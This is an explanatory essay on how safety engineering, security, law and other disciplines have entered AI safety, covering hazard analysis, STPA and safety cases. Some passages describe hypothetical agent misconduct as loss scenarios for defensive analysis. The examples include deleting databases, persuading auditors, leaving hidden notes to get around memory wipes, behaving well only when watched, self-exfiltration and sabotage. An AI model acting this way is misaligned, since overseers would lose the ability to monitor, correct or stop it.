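# Why some outside safety disciplines gained a foothold in AI safety and others did not

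## The five disciplines and what counts as a foothold

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most advanced systems. Its members work at universities, AI companies, non-profits, foundations and government institutes. The field took shape in the early 2000s. By then, other people had spent decades, and lawyers centuries, preventing harm from machines and the organisations that run them. Safety engineers, human factors specialists, security engineers, lawyers and social scientists have all since offered their methods to AI safety. The field now uses some of those methods daily but has barely touched others.

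### How the AI safety field formed

The earliest writing in the field was about machines that nobody could yet build. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length text from the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out how one might design the goals of an AI able to improve itself far beyond the human level. He refused to rely on any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected such safeguards to fail in the long term. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defining it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He gave the example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the earth and then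 parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom held that superintelligence would raise ethical issues "quite distinct" from those of existing automation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy coined the term "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its shorthand, "AI Safety", in 2010.

Researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley then applied the subject to existing machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every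 object it might throw out (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI employed researchers to work on these questions, and non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR were founded too, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. In November 2023 the British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute, and several other governments have since done the same.

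### The five disciplines

System safety engineering exists to prevent accidents in machines whose failure can kill people. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, write that it probably began in US military projects in the 1940s. Its central activity is hazard analysis, in which engineers identify the states of a system that could lead to a loss, write requirements that prevent those states or make them less harmful, and check the design against the requirements. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a version in which they examine who or what controls each part of the system. The discipline has authority in aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that software gets no certificate of its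 own because the hazards lie in its surroundings, so it is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular aircraft with a particular use.

Human factors is the study of how people perform when they work with machines and how to design the work accordingly. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes it as drawing on engineering psychology, ergonomics and accident analysis. Its specialists try to prevent accidents that happen when a design requires something people are bad at, such as watching a reliable machine for hours in case it fails. One of their best-known findings is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Their advice is influential in cockpits, control rooms and the design of medical devices, though Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it typically concerns trained operators, whereas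 anyone can use a chatbot.

Security engineers assume that someone is trying to make the system fail. They begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what the attackers want and what they can do. They then test defences by red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses. They work to prevent harms such as theft, sabotage and spying. Their field is already part of computing, and in many software companies a security team can hold back a release until someone fixes a flaw.

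Law differs from the other four disciplines because lawyers do not design the machine. Their best-known way to prevent harm is liability, which makes whoever causes harm through carelessness pay for it and so gives people a reason to take care beforehand. Legislatures add duties that apply before any harm occurs. Courts and regulators can enforce both against a company that disagrees, a power that engineers do not have as engineers.

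Social science, which includes psychology, sociology, economics and related fields, fits this list less neatly because most of it did not develop to prevent harm. Social scientists use experiments, surveys, interviews and fieldwork to find out whether a product or policy hurts people. Their most important idea for AI is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) quotes a researcher who complained of colleagues' "obsession with a single metric" and of scales from 0 to 100 that measure nothing in particular. Courts and health agencies use evidence from social scientists, but social scientists have little formal authority anywhere, and no machine needs their approval before it is sold.

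### Four degrees of uptake

Uptake is how far a field uses an idea from outside. Its four degrees are borrowing the words, using the method, having practitioners on staff, and giving them power over decisions.

A discipline's vocabulary is the easiest part for AI safety to adopt. Safety engineers use the term "Swiss cheese model" for placing several different barriers one behind another, so that a hole in one does not let an accident through. The interim scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul discussed the model. Bloomfield and Rushby then examined a number of company and national safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will handle dangerous capabilities, and found that none mentioned the model or the layered designs behind it.

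A method is in use when people carry out the procedure. Red teaming easily meets this test, and it appeared in the frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined. They count it among the "weak forms of AI assurance", but uptake measures use, not merit. A field may adopt a poor method or have good reasons to decline a respected one.

Having practitioners on staff is often a stronger commitment than using a method, but that depends on what the practitioners do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication. The employee recalled that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look and had little to do with its rigour. The lawyers in that group practise one of the five disciplines, but by this account they were protecting the company's reputation.

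Power over decisions means that someone applying the method can change or stop what a company does. In aviation, a system's finished safety argument supports the decision on whether the aircraft may enter service. The clearest counterpart in AI is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the EU AI Office demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, require changes where it finds a serious risk, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

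A discipline has a foothold in AI safety once the field regularly uses the discipline's method. Using its vocabulary is not enough, nor is giving someone a job title from the discipline if that person does other work.

### Import, reinvention and parallel work

Three different things can look like uptake to someone who only counts papers or job advertisements.

One kind of foothold is import, in which the AI safety field takes a method from elsewhere and keeps its name, so that anyone can look up how the original is supposed to work and say what the copy lacks. The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, came into AI this way. Amodei and colleagues proposed a less familiar import. For machine learning systems that meet conditions unlike their training data, they recommended tools that econometricians had developed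 for models they can specify only in part, and they credited econometrics.

Reinvention is harder to recognise because the name changes. McDermid and Jia, reviewing the five problems of 2016, remarked that avoiding negative side effects "equates to avoiding hazards" for a safety engineer. The two fields share this concern but approach it differently. A hazard analyst tries to identify what could go wrong with a particular machine in a particular setting. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could list every "vase" a robot might break, and looked instead for a general penalty on disturbing the environment, which the robot could perhaps learn over many tasks. Complaints of reinvention also come from within computer science. Researchers on natural language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks,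 tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

The remaining case, safety engineering, is a parallel community. Safety engineers have worked on machine learning for years, mostly in cars, aircraft and hospitals, and mostly without involvement from the AI safety field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites an engineering paper on safety in machine learning from 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems*. By 2020, safety engineers had a published American standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, and a process for building safety arguments about machine-learning components, AMLAS, which came from a research programme on autonomous systems.

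McDermid and Jia's case study illustrates this community's work. They rebuilt an AI system from earlier research that had learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and examined its doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They used clinical knowledge to identify one hazard, a sudden large change in dose, which can raise or lower blood pressure dangerously or disturb the heart's rhythm. The system's learned policy would have made such a change for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% under the treatment clinicians actually gave. McDermid and Jia turned the hazard into explicit safety requirements and returned to the learning stage to develop a safer policy.

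This is AI safety in any ordinary sense, but it isn't evidence that a company training general-purpose models has ever done a hazard analysis. McDermid and Jia reported that both communities held regular "AI Safety" events, but each event drew so heavily from one community that the two hardly met. They also reported that the safety engineers' initiatives were having limited impact on AI researchers, and that the safety engineers, their own side, were struggling with the subtleties of machine learning.

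### Safety and security

The word "safety" also causes confusion. Engineers of critical systems use it in a narrow sense. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. An autopilot that pushes the plane's nose down without a command is a safety problem, while a stranger tampering with the autopilot is a security problem that may well lead to a safety problem.

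AI researchers use "safety" for protection against both faults and attackers, probably in part because of how many of them think of their field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simple and appealing account on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On this account, it makes no difference whether the harm began with a fault or an attacker. The paper goes on to argue that the account fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field often talk.

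General-purpose models also blur the old distinction. Suppose a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions and obtains help with a weapon. The attack comes from the model's surroundings and the harm falls on them, while the model itself is unharmed. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues reserved "security" for attacks against a legitimate machine learning system and used "abuse" for attacks that an adversary carries out with one. An AI that works against its own operators, the case that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, is even harder to classify because the system itself is the adversary.

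The broad use of "safety" is defensible, but it can obscure what was tested. A company can describe red teaming as safety testing, consistent with the field's usage, and a reader cannot tell from the phrase whether anyone looked for hazards that involve no attacker. The names of government bodies are no more reliable. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and observers took the change as a sign that it would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech, which has little to do with the engineers' distinction between safety and security.

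### The uneven result

In 2016 security engineering and safety engineering were in roughly the same position, close to AI safety but not yet part of it. In their discussion of related work, Amodei and colleagues praised the researchers who had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning. They also listed security, abuse and policy as related problems and said that research on them had "both urgency and great promise", but their own paper was about accidents. The young field was open to outsiders in principle, and *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* recommended that same year that it adopt methods from more established sciences.

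Ten years on, security ideas such as threat models and red teaming are routine at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Safety cases have been partly adopted. Law binds the companies from outside, regardless of what their researchers think of it. Hazard analysis and human factors remain marginal. In a second paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that AI engineers are "often unaware" of principles that engineers of critical systems generally know. Both advocate for their own discipline and call themselves outsiders to AI, so their account alone does not establish how much the companies do.

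Much of social science is also marginal in AI safety, and the evidence for this comes from researchers in the field. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of whom they recruited through a conference that draws both groups, and interviewed 17 of them. The researchers broadly agreed that studies with human subjects produce valuable evidence about AI's harms, but such studies are rare in the field's published work.

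## Hazard analysis and the idea that safety belongs to the whole system

Hazard analysis, the central method that safety engineers have offered to AI developers, distinguishes between losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a death or the theft of private records. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company repairing a roof. The loss is a worker's death, and the hazard is a steep, bare edge that a worker could fall from. The company can fence this roof, but it leaves the neighbour's out of its analysis because it can't fence that one. Engineers concentrate on hazards because a bare edge may be there for weeks before anyone slips, which gives the company time to act.

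A component failure happens when a part stops working as designed, as when a tyre bursts. An emergent property belongs to a whole system but to none of its parts. A traffic jam is emergent, since it can form even when every car works properly. System safety engineers hold that safety is also an emergent property, and most of their criticism of AI research follows from that claim.

### Accidents with and without a broken part

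The older method of hazard analysis is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out its steps. Analysts list what each part has to do and the ways it could go wrong (its failure modes). For each failure mode, they write down the effect, the cause and the means of detecting it. They then score from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is and how hard the failure is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and address the failure modes with the highest numbers first. On a bicycle, a burst tyre might score 6, 5 and 2, which makes 60. A hidden crack in the front fork might score 10, 2 and 8, which makes 160, so the fork comes first even though it breaks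 less often.

FMEA works well when accidents begin with a broken part, but many do not. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the American accident investigators, who found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing its path. They also found that the design let a driver stop paying attention for long stretches. By their account, the accident could have happened without any part of the car breaking.

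Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built her theory around accidents of this sort. In the early 2000s she proposed that engineers treat an accident as a problem of control, in which someone or something should have kept the system out of a hazardous state but did not. Control in her sense includes commands, physical barriers, staffing rules and laws. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

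Leveson concluded that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who has done much to bring her work to AI, illustrates both points in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). A very accurate face recognition system is reliable, but it is dangerous when a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet planes fly safely because pilots train for sudden changes and get new measurements during the flight.

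### A coding agent on live servers

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas turned the theory into a procedure, STPA, and published a handbook for it in 2018. Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent repair faults on the live servers that hold its customers' accounts. An engineer gives the agent its tasks, an automated monitor reads each session after it ends, and a safety team can suspend the agent. Many of the details that follow come from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a similar arrangement where an agent writes code inside a generic frontier AI company.

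The analysts begin with losses. Customers might lose their data, outsiders might obtain private records, or the company might lose control of its own servers. Then come the hazards that could produce these losses:

- The agent has permissions that its task does not require.
- Its changes go live without an independent check.
- It works faster than anyone can notice a problem and step in.
- The company has come to depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

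Next the analysts draw the control structure. The safety team is at the top, the engineer below it, then the agent, and the servers at the bottom. Downward arrows show control actions, such as "suspend", "change permissions" and "run this command". Upward arrows show feedback, such as alerts, chat replies and server logs. The agent has two roles, because the engineer controls it and it controls the servers. The drawing alone can expose a gap. In this company, the safety team sees the monitor's summary of what the agent did, but no arrow runs directly from the servers to the team.

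The analysts then ask how each control action in the drawing could be unsafe, checking the four possibilities that STPA specifies.

| How the action is unsafe | The safety team suspends the agent | The agent runs a command on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is deleting accounts and nobody suspends it | The agent skips a clean-up and the disk fills |
| Wrongly given | The team suspends a healthy agent halfway through moving a database, leaving the data in pieces | The agent deletes a database in order to clear an error message |
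| Mistimed or out of order | The suspension comes after the deletions have reached the backups | The agent restarts the servers before it has copied the new settings to them |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The team lifts the suspension before anyone knows the cause | The agent breaks off a long copy before the last records are across |

The last row applies only to actions that go on for some time.

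The final stage of STPA is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. These explanations are called loss scenarios. In the case of the late suspension, the safety team might have had accurate information but waited because company rules required a manager's approval. The information might also have arrived late. OpenAI has described a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an internal agent's interaction and a human review, according to Carlucci and colleagues, and an agent can run many commands in that time. The order might have gone out promptly but missed its target because someone had moved the agent to a different machine. Or the agent might have stopped while background programs it had started kept running.

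Each scenario points to something the company can change. It can let the engineer on duty suspend the agent without asking anyone, hold commands that destroy data until a check is complete, and make a suspension cancel the agent's credentials and end every program it has started. Carlucci and colleagues also write fallback requirements for each hazard. If oversight has fallen behind, the company must slow the agent down until oversight catches up. If damage has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did during the gap and repair what can be repaired.

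In the case of the missing approval, the customers lost their data even though every part worked, so an FMEA that examined the agent, the monitor and the suspend button separately could easily pass all three.

### Early replies to the AI safety field

The first attempts to bring this thinking to AI were criticisms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper written in 2020 and posted online later, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of the five research problems of 2016 with real incidents. For safe exploration, they chose the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. A driver sat in the car because test cars are expected to fail, but the driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate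 safety culture".

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended, but in Raji and Dobbe's account of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations, a company gained accuracy by exposing its subscribers' viewing records. The same decision produced both the better recommendations and the loss of privacy, and "unintended side effect" is a poor description of a harm that one party imposes on another. To illustrate scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe used IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Because privacy law prevented access to patient records, the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Its recommendations did not change when doctors changed their practice after American regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer.

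Raji and Dobbe called their study an initial investigation, and its three hand-picked cases cannot show how often accidents have causes outside the model. The study does show that the 2016 categories lead an investigator towards the learning algorithm, when in Tempe it was more useful to ask why nobody was checking on the drivers.

In 2022 Dobbe developed the criticism into a programme by applying seven lessons from Leveson to AI. In her process model, a controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of what its actions do. Dobbe used this model to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and contained no information about how a false accusation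 affects a household. He also conceded that nobody should expect applying the methods to AI to be straightforward, because the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write their safety requirements.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

By then OpenAI had carried out a hazard analysis of its product Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported the analysis and cited Leveson. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues gave a fuller account in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Heidy Khlaaf did the work while at OpenAI.

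A hazard analyst usually starts out knowing roughly what a machine can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team first measured its abilities and found, for example, that it could reason about two or three variables in a program but did poorly with four or more. Because the standard industrial definitions of losses did not fit, the team then wrote a new list of four: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgment with serious consequences.

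Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and each combination called for a set response. A rating of 1A or 2B, among others, meant "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately." A 2C meant that upper management had to accept or reject the risk. In a simplified sample of the results, Codex's tendency to add bugs to code that already contained bugs was rated 2B. Security scanning, targeted training and better documentation would lower the rating to 2C. The risk that Codex could help someone build a weapons system was rated 1E, catastrophic but improbable, on the reasoning that Codex could handle only small, tightly specified problems.

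The analysis is closer to the older severity and probability tables than to STPA, but it is a real hazard analysis by people inside a company that trains frontier models. It also shows how quickly such work goes out of date. The rating for weapons depended on the model being weak, and Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk could grow as the model advanced. The agents that Carlucci and colleagues analysed four years later could work alone for hours or a whole day.

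In the same year, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who worked within the AI safety field, wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) as a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk. It opens with general concepts from hazard analysis and systems safety. Hendrycks later gave safety engineering a chapter in his 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for individual researchers choosing what to work on. That helped spread the vocabulary among people who would not read an engineering handbook, but researchers at that stage have no deployed system whose control structure they could draw.

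### What practitioners made of it

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six AI companies to find out whether they would use these methods if someone showed them how. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, Rismani spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using the example of a car tyre, and about five explaining STPA, using the example of a new surgical technique. The participants then talked through how they would apply the methods to a system they had assessed before.

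They strongly agreed that both methods would give structure to work that lacked it. Several liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they stand to lose, and one praised the "quadrant logic" of the four unsafe control actions. Their doubts were mainly about their employers. Product teams earn credit for launches, and an assessment that delays a launch counts against them. One product manager said the two processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Others did not see how to begin when a model has no defined use, and one research scientist said it is hard to get anyone in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system.

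These were first impressions from people who had no training in safety engineering and had spent only a few minutes learning about the methods. Rismani, who conducted all the interviews, and three co-authors held positions at Google. Most participants belonged to the responsible AI community, which overlaps only partly with AI safety. Their comments about incentives, however, came from years on the job, and a better handbook would not change those incentives.

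In their 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested STPA on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the method's concepts and steps carried over, with adjustments for opaque models and complex outputs, and they collected the adjustments in a guideline called PHASE. The insulin analysis alone took eight months of monthly meetings between the lead author and two of the researchers.

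### STPA reaches frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a problem from AI control, a line of AI safety research on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Other researchers had sketched a safety case for an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might smuggle out the company's secrets. Mylius, who did the work on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, listed 18 hazards for the same set-up and worked through examples from start to finish.

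Some of the loss scenarios concern people and organizations more than software. In one, the safeguards team detects a theft in progress but delays the shutdown because a research deadline is close and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent gradually persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless, which is easier because the same auditor always reviews it. In a more technical scenario, the company wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent leaves itself notes through small changes to files it is allowed to edit.

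Mylius compared these findings with the safety case sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and he did not have a second team examine the same set-up without STPA. The study therefore shows that STPA produces useful findings, but not that a few capable people would have missed them in an informal discussion. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might do as well.

Earlier that year, Dobbe had replied to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts. The survey describes system safety at the start of its part on managing risk but leaves it out of the executive summary. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which Dobbe said describes reliability. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and the harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and with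 which safeguards.

He is right that no test of outputs can establish safety in every setting, but the conclusion applies the word "system" too broadly. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, and the company has no surrounding system left to design. The company can decide only what the model can do, which is what many AI safety researchers study.

Later work has applied STPA to more of AI safety's own problems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to sort the causes of losing control of an AI system, with an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring agents as the example. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to systems that learn by trial and error.

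Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods and applied all three to public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with the relevant laws. The documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail. They name an officer who can authorise a model's internal use before a full audit is finished, but nobody responsible for withdrawing or narrowing that permission. They also mention a power to pause or restrict a model without saying who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that such a person may well exist but not appear in public documents. Even so, anyone outside the company would need to know who holds this power before they could check whether it works.

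### Objections and the engineers' answers

Aviation safety engineers rarely argue over what counts as a loss, because everyone agrees that a plane crash is one, but people disagree deeply about which effects of AI count as harm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon respond that STPA defines a loss by what stakeholders value, so analysts can include discrimination or the loss of a livelihood alongside death and damage. Making the list explicit helps somewhat, but what goes on it still depends on whom the analysts ask. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the company, and their six losses include its revenue and reputation but no deaths. They assigned deaths to society, which they treated as a separate system for someone else to analyse.

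Open-ended use is harder to deal with. The Codex team could assume that people would mostly ask for computer programs, but people may ask a general chatbot for anything from medical advice to help planning a wedding. Dobbe proposes keeping general-purpose models out of safety-critical work and building simpler ones for it. Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues instead analyse one deployment at a time, starting with the agents that AI companies use themselves. That seems more practical because the company knows the setting, employs everyone in the control structure and can change any part of it, but it leaves the public chatbot mostly unanalysed.

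For many AI safety researchers, the main difficulty is that the controlled part may itself plan. A capable agent can read the documentation of its own safeguards, and it might behave well only while it expects someone to be looking. Engineers can include such conduct in their scenarios. Mylius includes the persuaded auditor and the hidden notes, and Carlucci and colleagues list false feedback and a last-moment evasive action before shutdown. STPA makes an analyst consider every control action, but it cannot make the analyst think of every trick. The list will be least complete when the agent is more capable than the analyst, which is also when completeness matters most. STPA also doesn't show how to train a model that would not try such tricks. An engineer will reply that a company can cut the agent's network connection whatever its intentions are. The two sides disagree about how long outside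 constraints of that kind will hold, and Yudkowsky had already declined to rely on them in 2001.

STPA also takes time, which is a problem for firms that release models every few months. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the analysis was well worth the time, though the judgment was made with hindsight. Language models can now do much of the tedious work. Carlucci and colleagues had one generate about 250 loss scenarios and another sort them into some 30 types, but they warn that this may skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to STPA and describes a tool that runs it with language models. The paper then applies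 STPA to the tool itself, and one hazard it identifies is a report being emailed before its errors are resolved.

Automating hazard analysis to make it faster would not remove the obstacle that Rismani's interviewees described. A product manager who is paid to launch a product has little reason to welcome a list of 250 ways the launch could go wrong.

### How far hazard analysis has come

AI safety has adopted the vocabulary of system safety. Hendrycks teaches it, and an international survey of AI safety defines system safety in terms Dobbe could quote with approval. There is much less public evidence that anyone uses the method. OpenAI's work on Codex, done by a practitioner on its staff, reached the second degree of uptake for one product. On paper it also reached the fourth, because an "unacceptable" rating required the company to stop operations. Google also trains frontier models, but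 its trial of the method concerned the reliability of a service, not the safety of an AI.

Neither amounts to regular use. Mylius wrote in 2025 that the frontier companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. He recommended that companies without such a method have one or two people try STPA on a single threat. The 2026 analysis by Carlucci and colleagues also comes from outsiders reading public documents. Companies may be doing more than they publish, but on the published evidence, hazard analysis has not gained a foothold in AI safety.

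## Safety cases, a borrowed argument without its usual process

The safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, comes from the same engineers as hazard analysis, but AI companies have adopted it far more readily. Google DeepMind has published one, Anthropic regularly publishes long reports that resemble one, and the British government's AI institute has built a research programme around the idea. In older industries the argument grows out of engineering work that begins with the first design, whereas AI companies have mostly written theirs after finishing the model.

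### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 800 metres". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers insist on writing the argument down because good evidence often supports less than people assume. For instance, brake tests on dry track don't establish much about how well the brakes work on wet track.

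Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main claim is the "goal" at the top, a "strategy" divides it into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a "solution", which is a reference to data. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation with plainer names. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

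A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. Careful engineers look for defeaters in their own case and record them. Suppose the company whose coding agent repairs live servers wants to defend a single claim. A small case might run like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the agent deletes customer accounts by mistake, no customer loses data for good |
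| Setting | The current version of the agent, working only on the company's own servers |
| Argument | Staff can restore a deleted account for 24 hours, and the safety team will notice and stop a mass deletion well before then |
| Evidence on restoring accounts | Records of monthly trials in which staff deleted dummy accounts and brought them back |
| Evidence on stopping the agent | Logs of ten drills, in which the slowest suspension took 50 minutes |
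| Defeater | The agent's permissions may let it delete the backups too |
| Defeater | The safety team knew about the drills in advance and was watching |

Unannounced drills would address the doubt about the safety team. To address the doubt about the backups, the company has to change the design so that they are kept where the agent can't reach them. Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, will remain after every such measure, and someone with authority has to accept it or pay for further work.

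A team should start a safety case like this before it builds the agent. If it has to defend the claim about restoring accounts, it will ask where the backups should go while they are still easy to move. Once the agent is running, every incident is new evidence, and the team reopens the case for each new version. The case closes only when the company retires the agent and confirms that nothing it started is still running.

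However, the notation provides no method for finding hazards. If nobody had thought of the agent deleting accounts, the diagram would lack that branch but look just as complete.

### From nuclear plants to frontier models

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount. Regulations of 1992 required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce one, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The method suits a regulator that sets a goal and leaves the company to decide how to reach it and then defend that decision.

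Two papers brought the method to frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues pointed to its use in six British industries and described a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, cited its use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. They argued that safety cases would last longer than fixed rules in a fast-moving field and would put responsibility on the developer, who is best placed to work out reasonable precautions. They conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

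The British institute made safety cases a research agenda that same year. Its researchers and their partners wrote "sketches" and "templates" outlining arguments that a developer could make if the right evidence existed. One was for the claim that a model lacks the skill to help with a serious cyberattack. Another covered the agent that might smuggle out an AI company's secrets, and Mylius later applied STPA to the same set-up.

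Safety cases quickly entered the field's official documents. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, both took their definitions from Clymer's and Buhl's papers. Google DeepMind included safety cases in its safety framework. Anthropic committed to making an "affirmative case" for any future model that passed a certain capability threshold. It would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

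### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic practised writing a safety case on a model that had not reached the threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning that the model would act on its own, against its developers' wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report rates this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In a talk a few weeks later, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said the roughly 60-page document took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people.

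The team had meant to argue independently that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None of the three arguments was strong enough alone. Bowman said that if nobody monitors them, current models "can just do a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that Opus 4 had no hidden malign intentions, but he couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation makes the model act out of character. No frontier company, including Anthropic, had all the monitoring that the third argument would need.

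Instead, the team listed nine pathways to harm and argued about each separately. These included the model tampering with safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of its successors, copying itself out of the company, and skewing decisions inside a major government. Each argument combined a few dozen small claims over a couple of pages. The team was least able to rule out the model leaking Anthropic's secrets to damage the company, which is also the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe.

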